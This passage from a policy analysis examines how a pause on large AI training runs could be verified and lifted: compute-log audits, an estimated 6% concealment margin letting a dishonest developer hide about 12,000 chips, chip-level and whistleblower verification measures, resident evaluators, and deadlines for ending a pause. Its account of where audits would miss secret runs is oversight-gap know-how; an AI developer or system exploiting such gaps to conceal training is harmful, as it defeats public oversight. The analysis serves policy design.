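The developer in the example announced its run. A dishonest developer might not, and would be much harder to catch than a chipmaker building a factory, because 100,000 chips in an existing data centre could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. The building would look much the same from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

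Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, including its type, the user, the model, the data and the GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use). An independent auditor would check the logs, and the company would publish the totals. They concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even then.

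If that means a developer could conceal 6% of its computing power, the developer in the example could hide 12,000 chips, which could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The audit would therefore expose a secret run that used half of the developer's chips, but it would miss a run about a third the size of the 10²⁶ threshold. Judging by Kaplan's figures, runs of that size may matter, and better algorithms will make them matter more.

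The estimate also concerns a system that companies have yet to adopt. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify limits on large-scale AI work, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They were similarly cautious, finding that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

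With current methods, an auditor could probably confirm that a cooperative developer had stopped a very large training run, but could not prove that a hostile developer had no small run anywhere. An audit of a company's logs would also miss any chips it never declared, though records of chip sales and electricity use might reveal a large undeclared cluster.

People inside the company may be the better source. Many engineers would know about a secret run, and the draft could offer those who report it the rewards and protection from retaliation that the CHIPS regulation lacks. Resident evaluators would help too. Anthropic agreed in October to outside assessment by METR, which reported a month later that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic voluntarily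 let outsiders study its internal research and publish a sensitive result, but a pause condition would have to keep evaluators in place even if the company no longer wanted them there.

### Ending or changing the pause

A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes ends on a set date, even if the model is no safer by then. The draft ends a pause only when the evaluator accepts the developer's evidence that its safeguards match the model's capabilities. But an overcautious evaluator might never accept it.

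To limit that risk, the evaluator would have to tell the developer what evidence was missing and rule on any new submission within 14 days. If the evaluator missed the deadline, the pause would continue, but the government would owe the developer about $3.2 million a day for its 100,000 idle chips. The payment would give officials a reason to hurry, and continuing the pause would prevent the developer from restarting training merely because an office was short of staff.

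The draft bars amendments while a case is open and requires the evaluator to publish and explain any other amendment before it takes effect. A government could still replace the evaluator with a more obliging one. That would be harder if Congress had set the evaluator's term of office and the duty to pause in a statute, since the CHIPS conditions that came from Congress mostly survived Intel's renegotiation.
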